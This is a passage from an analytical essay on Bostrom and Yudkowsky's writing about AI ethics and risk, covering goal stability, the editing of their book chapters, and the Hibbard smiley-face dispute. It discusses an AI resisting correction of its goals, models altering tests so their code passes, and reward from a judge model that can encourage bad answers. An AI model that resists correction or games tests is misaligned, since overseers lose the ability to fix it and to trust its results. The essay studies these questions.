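The first is that an AI could be sapient without being sentient. It might reason, plan and keep promises without having any experiences. The "zombie" familiar from philosophy also has no experiences, but it is physically identical to a human being. An AI could have a completely different physical structure, which makes its lack of experiences easier to imagine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether such a being would have any moral status, and remark that the question had received little attention because everyone assumes that human persons are sentient.

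Schwitzgebel thinks an AI with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it could be one. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone with the ability to have a sense of justice and a conception of what makes life worth living. They argue that neither ability requires sentience. They don't believe current AI systems have these abilities, or that future systems will have them unless developers deliberately build them in.

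Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view partly avoids the problem with the substrate principle. If personhood depends on what a being can do, people could recognise an artificial person without solving the problem of consciousness. They would still need to tell a real sense of justice from a good imitation, which may be almost as difficult. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that persons exercise these abilities over a whole life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

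Many readers will object that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that nobody would describe what we owe to people purely in terms of their pleasure and pain. That is true, but it doesn't show that experience is unnecessary, since every person we know of has experiences. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad mention several other theories on which an AI without consciousness might still matter morally, including some that give moral weight to satisfying desires or to acting as an agent.

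### Subjective time and rapid copying

The second difference is speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask readers to imagine an *upload*, a computer program that reproduces how a particular human brain works, based on a detailed scan. If the upload is conscious and runs on a faster computer, the outside world will seem to it to slow down. At 1,000 times human speed, it could finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped coffee mug fell to the floor.

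The upload would actually do more thinking each second, which is different from misjudging the time. Someone on a stimulant may feel that more time has passed than really has, but the drug probably doesn't make the brain's basic processes run much faster.

| | 1,000 times human speed | 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in one second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Real time for one subjective year | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
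| Subjective length of four real years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |
| Real time for four subjective years | 35 hours | 2 minutes |

The chapter gives the subjective year at the higher speed as 31 seconds (a year has about 31.6 million seconds). The bottom two rows show why this matters. If a court sentences an upload to four years in prison, it has to decide whether to count subjective or objective years. At 1,000 times human speed, the sentence would last 4,000 years for the prisoner if the court counts objective years, or end in about a day and a half if it counts subjective ones.

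Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. They acknowledge that they don't argue for this principle. It has some appeal, because what seems bad about a long pain is how much of it the sufferer goes through. But it also implies that a doctor should help the AI before a human patient in equally intense pain, because one minute of pain would feel like nearly 17 hours to the faster mind.

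The third difference is that an AI can copy itself as quickly as a computer can copy a file, and each copy is mature from the start. If one upload wanted as many descendants as possible, and their number doubled every hour, there would be about 8.6 billion after 33 hours, more than the number of people on Earth. In practice, a shortage of computers would stop the growth before then.

Many societies accept that people may decide how many children to have and that the state should support children whose parents can't. Together, the two rules would commit a society to supporting its population even if it grew much faster than the economy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that such rules are not basic moral truths. The rules work because human pregnancies last nine months and children take 15 to 20 years to grow up, and they would have to change for beings that have a different biology or are not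 biological.

The effects of speed and copying also multiply. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed could suffer almost two years of pain in total in one real minute. For this reason, Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning about an "explosion" of artificial suffering. They also mention the difficulty of counting minds, which the 2014 chapter doesn't consider. The philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a thousand people using one language model are talking to the model, to the hardware running it, or to something that exists only in each conversation. Depending on the answer, the same suffering could involve one victim or a thousand.

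### Superintelligence and the two earlier chapters

The last part returns to danger. Bostrom and Yudkowsky restate Good's feedback loop and add that people could start a similar one by improving their own intelligence with brain implants. They also describe a simpler route, which is to speed up a humanlike mind. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 150 metres a second, roughly one two-millionth of the speed of light. It should therefore be physically possible to build a brain that thinks like a human a million times as fast. Such a mind would still have to wait about 2,700 subjective years for the result of an experiment that took a day.

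"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI for three ways of imagining a mind smarter than ours. It might resemble a brilliant person who makes money and patents inventions, or a civilisation centuries ahead of ours, or it might differ from a human mind as much as a human mind differs from a dog's. The last comparison draws on Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

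"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" cites the 2008 chapter on cognitive biases for the claim that people may reason badly about global catastrophes. It adds its own example, *good-story bias*, which Bostrom had published in 2002. Films in which heroes defeat an army of robots are common, while films in which humanity suddenly dies out are rare, so people may find the first outcome more plausible than it is.

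These citations give the two earlier chapters authority, but readers should treat it with some caution, since Yudkowsky was citing himself and Bostrom was citing a book he had co-edited. Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote six of the 22 works listed in the published version. That isn't unusual in a small field, but the references to the 2008 chapters add no independent support. The 2014 chapter barely argues for a rapid rise in intelligence, so a reader who wants that argument has to go back to the 2008 chapter on AI.

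### Whether an AI would keep its goals

The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" because clever beings find their way round any barrier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept for the sake of argument that an AI could rewrite its own code however it liked. They reply, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that an AI able to become hostile wouldn't necessarily want to. Their example this time is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

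Suppose an AI has goal U and is considering replacing it with goal V. It makes the choice while it still has goal U, so it compares how much of U it expects to achieve in each case. An AI that pursues V will usually achieve less of U, so it keeps U. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude from this argument and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro that most self-modifying minds will probably have stable goals, and that their initial design can therefore have lasting effects.

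There are some exceptions. Suppose taking the pill will lead Gandhi to kill ten people, but someone promises to save 1,000 lives if he takes it. If his goal is to minimize deaths, he should take it. An AI could face a similar choice if people or other AIs could inspect its goals and would cooperate only with a certain kind of mind.

The argument also depends on the AI having one consistent goal to protect. Many people have conflicting goals. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and might gladly take a pill that changed what they wanted. An AI with conflicting goals could likewise choose to change them. It could also change itself in a way it didn't intend, a danger Yudkowsky had discussed in 2008.

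The claim is therefore plausible for AIs that already have consistent goals and understand what each change will do, a narrower group than most self-modifying minds. It also doesn't cover changes that people make to an AI. Developers currently change a model's behaviour by retraining it, without needing its agreement.

Stable goals are reassuring only if the goals are good. An AI with a harmful goal would have the same reason to resist having that goal corrected as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. So the argument that answers Kurzweil also means that a mistake in the first design could be very hard to fix.

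### Whether Bayesian AI would be safer

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think researchers could already apply this by favouring designs whose goals are more likely to survive repeated self-improvement. They suggest that Bayesian AI is more promising in this respect than genetic algorithms, though they call the suggestion controversial.

A Bayesian system represents its beliefs as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule,

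P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is new evidence. If it also chooses actions by *expected utility*, it gives every possible outcome a score, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Its goals are in the scores and its beliefs are in the probabilities. In principle, someone could improve the way it forms beliefs and check that the scores had stayed the same.

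A genetic algorithm offers no such separation, because it keeps whatever works. Human evolution illustrates the risk. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sex, status and affection, and later invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

This is a fair reason to prefer the Bayesian design in principle, but in practice a powerful system would have to approximate Bayesian calculations, because exact ones become impossibly long when many variables interact. The approximations could be as hard to understand as a neural network, and goals and beliefs might no longer be separate. A clear goal can also be the wrong one. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter that pursued communism regardless of the results would be no safer if its programmers could read that goal in its code.

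Today's most capable systems use neural networks, so we can't test the comparison directly from experience. In the first part of the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave complicated neural networks and genetic algorithms as examples of systems in which an auditor might never find out why the bank rejected someone. If that is right, researchers took a less transparent route than the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommended, though the recommended route might not have led to an AI of similar ability.

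### Archimedes and moral progress

Even an AI with stable and well-understood goals could be a disaster if its makers' morals were bad. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that the mathematician Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. There is no reason to think people today have got everything right either, and future generations may be shocked by something hardly anyone now questions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, half seriously, that these generations might regard compulsory schooling as child abuse, or might think it abusive to let anyone leave school at 18.

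Archimedes couldn't have solved the problem by making the AI's values change at random, since most random changes would be foolish. He also shouldn't have given it an improved version of Greek ethics, because he would have improved the wrong things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what method could have led him to an acceptable result even if nobody could tell him which of his beliefs were mistaken. They think people today are in the same position, and that the builders of a superintelligence should aim for something kinder than human beings.

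The Archimedes example shows why we might not want an AI to keep its values, even though the Gandhi example shows why it might. An AI could keep its values and still improve morally if what stayed fixed was a way of deciding which moral changes are improvements. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is a method of this kind. The chapter doesn't mention this proposal or use the term Friendly AI. A reader who searched the draft for "friendly" reported in the forum post *LINK* that the word wasn't there.

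The question also assumes that the changes since ancient Greece were progress. Most people would agree that abolishing slavery was, but any society that judges the past by its own standards will find that history has been moving towards them. Archimedes might have looked at our morals and seen decline. To side with us, his AI would need reasons he could have recognised too. If he accepted slavery because he believed slaves couldn't reason for themselves, the AI could discover that he was wrong and reject slavery on his own principles. If he knew they could reason and didn't care, no further facts would help, and it is much harder to say what he should have programmed.

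## How the editors selected, checked and presented the chapters

Editors and early readers had several chances to challenge these arguments before publication. Most of the evidence about what they did comes from the 2008 book's acknowledgements and introduction, and from emails Yudkowsky sent in June 2006. Much less evidence is available for the Cambridge handbook.

### Choosing the risks and the authors

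Global Catastrophic Risks put AI beside asteroids and pandemics, a choice that needed some justification in 2008. On page 6, the editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, start by noting that the evidence is better for some risks than for others. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from old craters and surveys of the sky. Nobody has comparable data on a biological attack by terrorists in the next decade, or on a worldwide totalitarian regime by the end of the century, so anyone assessing those risks has to rely largely on analogies and personal judgment. The editors prefer rigorous methods where they exist, but they think it would be "misplaced scientism" to consider only risks that suit such methods, since that would leave out many of the largest ones. They also reject a sharp division between scientific and speculative risks, because some risks are simply harder to analyse than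 others.

This is a good reason to include AI, but a reader who doubts an argument from analogy has little to check it against, whereas new craters could show that an astronomer's estimate is wrong. In a related footnote, the editors concede that a drunk who looks for his keys where the light is best isn't necessarily irrational, and that a scientist may do more good by solving a minor problem than by failing to solve a major one.

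The editors included particle accelerators in Global Catastrophic Risks even though they thought the experiments were very probably harmless, so a risk's inclusion doesn't mean they thought it was large. They say it can be useful to learn that a risk is small. They also warn readers not to treat a chapter's length as a measure of how seriously they take a risk. The AI chapter is the second longest in the book, after the one on nuclear terrorism, and Yudkowsky's two chapters together fill 67 pages, about an eighth of the main text.

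The editors don't explain how they picked their authors or why they gave Yudkowsky two chapters. They had few alternatives for the AI chapter, because hardly anyone was writing at length about AI as a danger to humanity. The biases chapter is better evidence of their confidence in him, because he hadn't run the experiments it describes, and dozens of psychologists could have written it, including those who had.

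### Who read the drafts

The editors thank only one person for reading a whole draft, Cosma Shalizi, whom they call a "physicist and polymath", and they describe his reading as close, critical and immensely helpful. They also thank three people at Oxford University Press for their interest and guidance, and two others for "scientific assistance", without saying what it involved. One of the two, Peter Taylor, wrote the chapter on insurance.

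Shalizi was probably not chosen for his enthusiasm about superintelligence. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argues that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He finds in that period the features people expect of a future Singularity, including unpredictable exponential growth in technology, upheaval in how people live, and vast inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding. The systems he means are markets and bureaucracies, which he says calculate ceaselessly but are not intelligent in the way people are.

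The post is partly playful. Shalizi calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" that he had held for many years, so he may well have believed it when he read the draft. But he doesn't mention Yudkowsky's chapter or answer Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Someone could agree that factories and markets transformed the world and still expect AI to transform it again. The editors don't say what Shalizi thought of the AI chapter, or whether Yudkowsky changed anything in response to his comments. Even a learned reader could hardly check, as a specialist would, every chapter of a book that runs from the death of stars to nuclear terrorism.

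Yudkowsky also found more readers himself. At the end of the AI chapter, he thanks ten people for their comments and criticisms, including Hanson, Hibbard and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had co-edited a book on artificial general intelligence, and Hibbard had published his own proposals for safe superintelligence. Hanson, who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, called the biases draft "excellent" in a reply to Yudkowsky's email about the drafts, but was more critical of the AI draft.

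Yudkowsky's readers gave the drafts real scrutiny, but he could ignore any of their comments, unlike a journal author facing referees. When he sent the drafts to the mailing lists, he said he might not have much time for further editing.

The printed AI chapter shows signs of hurried revision. Two works appear twice in its reference list. The list gives pages 1550 to 1604 for one of them, the introduction to a magazine issue, although another article in the same issue is on pages 12 to 17. Yudkowsky writes on page 339 that the year is 2007, but a footnote to the same paragraph describes the field "as of 2006". These slips suggest light copy-editing, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone had examined the argument.

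The only evidence for the Cambridge handbook is an acknowledgement in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky thank the editors for detailed comments on an earlier version of the ethics chapter. The editors, Frankish and Ramsey, are philosophers who write about the mind, so they were well placed to criticise the discussion of moral status, but probably less so to judge whether a Bayesian AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself.

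### The request for named opponents

On 6 June 2006, two days after sending out the drafts, Yudkowsky told the mailing lists that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was arguing against. This is the clearest sign that the editors tried to influence how he argued, although he doesn't say whether they had read a draft by then. The request was sensible, because having to quote opponents makes it harder for an author to invent weak ones.

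Yudkowsky felt he couldn't cite sources for most of the views, because he had come across them in conversation or on email lists and thought it unfair to treat an email written in half an hour like a journal article. Hibbard was an exception. Yudkowsky had read Hibbard's book online, then searched his articles for a journal passage with the same ideas. He found one from 2001, in which Hibbard proposes that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that this should become the basis of their own values. In his email, Yudkowsky describes the source as a peer-reviewed AI journal, but the chapter's reference list shows a three-page article in *ACM SIGGRAPH Computer Graphics*.

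The quotation led to a public quarrel between Yudkowsky and Hibbard, whom he was criticising. The printed chapter has a footnote that directs readers to both men's replies, which is the most visible effect of outside criticism on the text.

Yudkowsky doesn't name many of the chapter's other opponents. On page 317 he answers a "common reaction" that Friendly AI is impossible, and on page 326 he answers people who say there is no need to worry about it yet. Readers can't tell who these people were or whether they had better arguments than the ones he reports. The editors had asked for the right thing but published the chapter largely without it.

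Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning machine, to show how an AI's goals could go wrong. He thought it was the only proposal precise enough that its author couldn't escape criticism by saying his own algorithm would be different. But explaining AIXI would have taken far too many pages, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it, let alone a general academic audience. The chapter used the tank story instead, which is easier to follow but almost certainly untrue.

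### What "peer-reviewed" could mean

Oxford University Press advertised Bostrom and Ćirković's book with a line from a review in *Nature* that called it "a mine of peer-reviewed information" on the great risks facing humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book uses a shortened version of the sentence. The reviewer may have meant only that the authors drew on research from refereed journals, but a buyer could easily conclude that specialists had refereed every chapter.

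The book fits the weaker meaning better. Its editors say Shalizi read the whole draft but don't mention referees for individual chapters. They may have used referees without saying so, and the press may have asked for its own reports, but no referee's report on any of Yudkowsky's chapters seems to be public.

Even the weaker meaning fits Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on biases, which mostly summarises published experiments, much better than his chapter on AI. In the AI chapter, he writes that he had never seen Friendly AI discussed in the technical literature as a technical problem. His search turned up mainly short, non-technical papers that were unconnected to each other and shared no major reference except Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", from a 1942 science-fiction story.

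Yudkowsky mentions two partial exceptions in footnotes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook had a section on the ethics and risks of AI that mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, and a magazine had published a special issue on machine ethics, mostly about systems expected in the near future. His search may have missed other work, particularly work that didn't use his own term, "Friendly AI". But if he was broadly right, the editors would have struggled to find a specialist referee who didn't already know him. They could still have asked a computer scientist to check his claims about neural networks, or an economist to check his claims about growth.

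Some editors of academic books send chapters to referees. Muehlhauser wrote in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* that a later chapter on much the same subject was "under peer review" for a book from the academic publisher Springer. Yudkowsky, in the email of 6 June 2006, mentions a request from his editors but no referees. That is only weak evidence that there were none, because the book was still two years from publication.

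### How the editors introduce the AI chapter

Bostrom and Ćirković introduce the AI chapter on pages 17 and 18, after pandemics. They say that AI, unlike pandemics, is neither a present nor an imminent danger, and that people disagree more about whether it is a serious concern. However, they think that in the long term the development of AI more capable than the human brain can be seen as one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and "arguably, even as the main challenge".

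The two statements are compatible, because a danger can be both disputed and very large. But the second is a strong claim to make in an introduction without arguing for it, as the editors do. Yudkowsky's chapter is unlikely to have persuaded them of it, because Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for years, and the chapter cites two of his papers.

The chapter then separates the question of when AI will reach human ability from the question of how quickly it will go far beyond it. Someone might expect human-level AI to take a century and far greater AI to follow within a week. So a sceptic about a rapid jump can't rely on dates and has to explain why improvement would stay gradual.

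The editors restate Friendly AI as a goal system that "aligns the system's goals with genuine human values". This is close to what people now call AI alignment, and easier for a newcomer to understand than Yudkowsky's description of it as choosing an optimization process with a particular target. The word "genuine" is difficult to apply, because if people disagree about values, or hold some that they would give up on reflection, somebody has to decide which ones count.

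The editors also spell out Yudkowsky's idea of technical failure. They include both faulty implementation and unforeseen consequences of how the builders specified the target. This makes it clearer that code can run exactly as written and still cause a disaster.

The editors are careful to attribute the more alarming conclusions to Yudkowsky. They write that he "regards" both kinds of failure as very serious existential risks, and that he concludes people must learn to make a superintelligence friendly before they learn to build one. On page 19, they explain that Hanson's analysis of social collapse doesn't apply to superintelligence "as envisaged by Yudkowsky", because in that scenario humanity would probably be either completely safe or doomed, with little chance of anything in between. That fits the fast case Yudkowsky considered, but not the gradual one.

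The editors offer no objections to Yudkowsky's argument, but when they discuss the chapter on particle accelerators, they point out that the physicists who assess the danger belong to a profession that wants the experiments to go ahead. They could have raised a similar question about Yudkowsky, whose institute existed to work on the problem he was describing. The book does contain some material for a sceptic. James Hughes's chapter on apocalyptic beliefs has a section called "The singularity and techno-millennialism", and in the introduction the editors quote his warning that few people are immune to such biases. But they don't connect the warning with AI.

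The editors are much warmer about Yudkowsky's biases chapter than about his other one, which they treat as a case worth hearing. They say that any sophisticated contributor to the study of these risks, whether a scientist or a policy adviser, ought to know every effect in the biases chapter. They also treat it as guidance for reading the rest of the book, reminding readers of overconfidence when they discuss how far to trust physicists' calculations about accelerators.

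### Rees's foreword and the publisher's description

In the foreword, Martin Rees writes three short sentences about AI (page x). He raises the topic as a question, says that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people ever need to make, and recommends keeping our minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction. The remark about the last invention echoes Good's 1965 paper, though Rees doesn't name it. He doesn't say whether such a machine would be dangerous.

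He had much more to say about nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered viruses. He expected people to face the misuse of biology within ten or twenty years and put AI among the possibilities for later in the century. Near the end he wrote that "some of the scenarios" in the book deserve more attention, without saying which. His praise for the collection therefore isn't an endorsement of Yudkowsky's argument, although he said he had once thought speculation of this kind had no bearing on practical policy and had changed his mind.

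The publisher's description of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, which the Oxford Martin School also uses on its page for the book, lists "general artificial intelligence" among the gravest risks of the twenty-first century, next to nuclear war and global warming, without the editors' qualifications. It credits the book to 25 "leading experts", while the figure on the Future of Humanity Institute's page is 26. There are 24 chapter authors, and adding Bostrom makes 25 and then Rees 26, so both figures include Yudkowsky. The description therefore presents him as an expert of the same standing as the judge Richard Posner and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek.

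## Critics' objections to the drafts in 2006

In 2006, two years before the publisher presented Yudkowsky as a leading expert, other AI researchers publicly told him that parts of his chapters were wrong. He had asked for corrections on 4 June, when he emailed both drafts to eight mailing lists. In the email, he called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, so any mistakes in it would be among the first things newcomers read on the subject. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected to the chapter's treatment of his own proposal. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, had attacked part of the biases chapter a month earlier.

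The emails are dated, so we can follow what each man said before the book went to press. They are poor evidence of what readers in general thought, because nobody had to reply, and those who didn't may have agreed, disagreed or never opened the files. Hibbard collected his exchange with Yudkowsky on his own website, though he included both men's messages.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

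Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years. He wanted these machines to love people rather than be controlled by laws like Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire this learned ability into more complex machines, which would get a positive signal when people were happy and a negative one when they were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and value it.

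Yudkowsky quotes this plan in the AI chapter and then tells the story of the tank photographs. He asks whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, an AI that had this network built in and had enough power might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky had made nearly the same objection to Hibbard three years before. In a May 2003 email, Hibbard (2003) quotes him as saying that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. He added that the plan would appear to work until the AI was able to replace people.

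The quotation in the chapter stops just before Hibbard adds that machines could also value people's health and wealth. He then warns against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since the machine might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. Quoting these lines would have made Hibbard look more careful but wouldn't have answered the objection, because the warning is about how to add up happiness and Yudkowsky was asking what the machine would count as happiness.

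### The three complaints

Hibbard (2006) raised three complaints in *Re: Two draft papers* on 5 June. The first was that Yudkowsky's tank story described the failure of someone else's idea, since Hibbard had never said that his machines should use neural networks like the Army's.

The next day, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. He added that Hibbard hadn't described an algorithm that avoided the problem or warned his readers about it. Hibbard later replied that he was defending reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which behaviour brings rewards, and that many different algorithms could do this.

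Hibbard was right that a reader of the chapter could wrongly connect him with the Army's network. But his plan starts with a machine that learns to recognise happiness from examples, and any such machine can learn the wrong thing. Calling the whole system reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because part of the system still has to recognise when a reward is due.

His second complaint was that the smiley-face example assumed an absurdly bad machine. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one, and that such contradictions showed Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over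 reason".

Yudkowsky's answer was that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way people want. On 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley face from a smiling person. He then imagined an AI that learns from 15 labelled examples and later meets 18 new things. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

| | Rule people intended | Another rule that fits |
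|---|---|---|
| **Learned from:** 3 human smiles | yes | yes |
| **Learned from:** 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | no | no |
| **Met later:** 2 human smiles | yes | yes |
| **Met later:** 3 smiley faces | no | yes |
| **Met later:** 13 animals, boats, galaxies and tiny factories | no | no |

The rules differ only on smiley faces, and the new items don't show which rule people had in mind. Nothing in a photograph of a tank marks it as a good example. In the chapter, Yudkowsky uses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term *mind projection fallacy* for the error of mistaking something about one's own mind for a property of the object. More computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information is about what people want.

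The AI also wouldn't necessarily correct the rule once it was clever enough to see the mistake. Yudkowsky had said on 6 June that nobody hands the AI its code to look over, because "The AI *is* the code." Its trainers wouldn't catch the mistake either, because a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces for them to mark as wrong, and by the time it can, it is too powerful to correct.

In his best reply, on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out that people agree almost completely about what counts as a human being, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to sort things as they do. This supplies the missing information, but such an AI would be aiming at signs of agreement, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might provide those.

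Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, as Hibbard's own 2001 design shows. Hibbard proposed to train a relatively simple machine to recognise happiness and then permanently build what it had learned into a much more capable one. The part that could control the galaxy would be separate from the part that judged smiles, so the first could be far cleverer than the second without contradiction.

Yudkowsky overstated his case when he said that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tank photographs in the same way. If two rules fit the examples, a different network might learn either of them. In the same email, he imagined a slightly different algorithm that learned to detect tanks after training on the same photographs. His argument shows that a galaxy of smiley faces is possible, but not that it is likely.

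Third, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had criticised an old idea. In a 2004 conference paper, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with two processes that both keep learning. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing. The other learns how to behave, with happiness as its reward. On 7 June, Hibbard said he now rejected hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead.

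Yudkowsky refused, because he saw no relevant difference between the two versions and the later paper had no paragraph that would make as much sense to an outsider. He said he wouldn't like anyone to quote *Creating Friendly AI* as a warning either, but couldn't justly prevent it if they made clear that he had moved on. He offered Hibbard a footnote saying that Hibbard had moved on too.

That was a fair compromise, but the versions differ in that people can correct an AI that keeps learning for as long as they have some influence over it. In the new design, though, the AI learns who counts as human from those it already counts as human, so an early mistake could confirm itself.

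### Happiness and what people say they want

In the same email of 7 June, Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. If it was friendliness, he wanted Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the proposal. This AI would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human and would predict what made each person happy in the long term. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and would count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people.

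Yudkowsky said he meant a failure of friendliness, but he dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Hibbard reasonably asked for a stronger target, but most of his conditions are patches for particular disasters, and a patch can cause another disaster. For example, an AI that counted everyone who had died as maximally unhappy might prefer that nobody else be born.

Another list member, Robin Lee Powell, thought the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. On 8 June, Hibbard replied that the AI should aim for long-term satisfaction with life, including love, meaningful work and an active social life. He asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would give them permanent pleasure, when Powell could see that they wouldn't want it. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the AI would care only about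 making them happy.

This states the problem more clearly than the smiley faces do, because Powell's AI doesn't misunderstand anyone. Hibbard said what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the AI would take it into account. But it could treat a protest as evidence of how someone feels now and still overrule them if it predicted they would be happier afterwards.

Neither man changed the other's mind about the main point, though Hibbard wrote in his last message that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky repeated the smiley-face argument in a later blog post, *Magical Categories*, and quoted Hibbard's remark about drama.

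Hibbard and Yudkowsky were on better terms by 2012. Hibbard's list of his writings and talks, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a piece from that September called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". He had found a mistake in the column, though it may not have been the one Yudkowsky alleged. In December he won a Singularity Institute prize for a paper on AI safety and became a research associate at the institute.

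### Do language models weaken the argument?

Hibbard's prediction about recognition has held up well. Today's language models can explain why a galaxy of smiley faces would be a disaster, and they usually interpret vague requests correctly. This weakens the 2008 argument to the extent that it relied on machines learning the wrong categories.

The smiley-face example does rely on that. The AI goes wrong because its training covered too few cases, but developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which covers a great many. They can also use one model to judge another's behaviour, and the judging model would be much less likely than the simple recogniser Hibbard proposed in 2001 to accept a smiley face. Pope's argument about human training data supports the same conclusion, and so does Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's objection to dismissing a model's good behaviour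 as an act.

Yudkowsky can reply that he never expected a superintelligence to be confused about smiles. He said so in June 2006, and he and Soares make the same point when they compare a chatbot to an actor. Models that cheat on coding tasks are a minor example of the gap between knowing what people want and doing it. A model that alters a test so that its code will pass could probably explain, if asked, that the programmer wanted code that works.

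Using a model as the judge doesn't completely close the gap. Training rewards the AI for answers the judge approves, so it will also encourage any bad answers the judge approves. Yudkowsky's loudspeakers are an extreme case.

Language models therefore weaken the claim that machines will learn the wrong categories, but not the claim that an AI can understand a value without acting on it. The second claim is correct, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen. The models' usual helpfulness is some evidence that training can get an AI to act on the values it understands, at least while people can check the results. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI too powerful for anyone to check, and today's models provide only indirect evidence about such an AI.

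### Loosemore and the Linda experiment

The dispute over the biases chapter began on 3 May 2006 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky controlled, during a discussion of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky (2006) posted a draft of his section on the conjunction fallacy and said that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* contained far too many details to be true. About two hours later, Loosemore (2006) attacked the section in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*.

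Loosemore argued that the students in the Linda experiment had understood the question as people normally would, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky replied that this was a very old hypothesis that experiments had refuted many times, and that Loosemore should read the literature.

He was right that researchers had tested it. In one version of the experiment, each person saw only one of the two statements, so they couldn't read anything into the contrast between them. Collins quotes the result in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Among 86 people who ranked five statements from most to least probable, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4.

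Loosemore had anticipated evidence of this kind. In another experiment, one group judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. A second group gave a higher probability to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California. Loosemore suggested that the first group hadn't thought of earthquakes, while the second took for granted that an earthquake would cause the flood and judged how likely a deadly earthquake was. The answers are inconsistent even if he was right, as he may well have been, because a flood in California is also a flood in North America. Yudkowsky similarly thought the extra detail supplied a plausible cause.

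Loosemore also tried the bet on the coloured die and picked the longer sequence, which can't be the better choice. He said he had been hurrying and had noticed the proportion of greens. In an email on 25 August, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this is the standard explanation of the mistake: people choose the sequence that looks most like the die. In the original study, 76% of the participants switched to the shorter sequence when the researchers explained why it was better.

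Loosemore's wider and stronger point was that a forecaster who describes several trends may be offering separate reasons for one conclusion, and more reasons can make a conclusion more probable. The conjunction rule counts against a forecast only if every detail has to be true. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in May, when he said he ought to show that a particular detail in Kurzweil's book was wrong, since otherwise the same complaint would apply to a detailed physics textbook.

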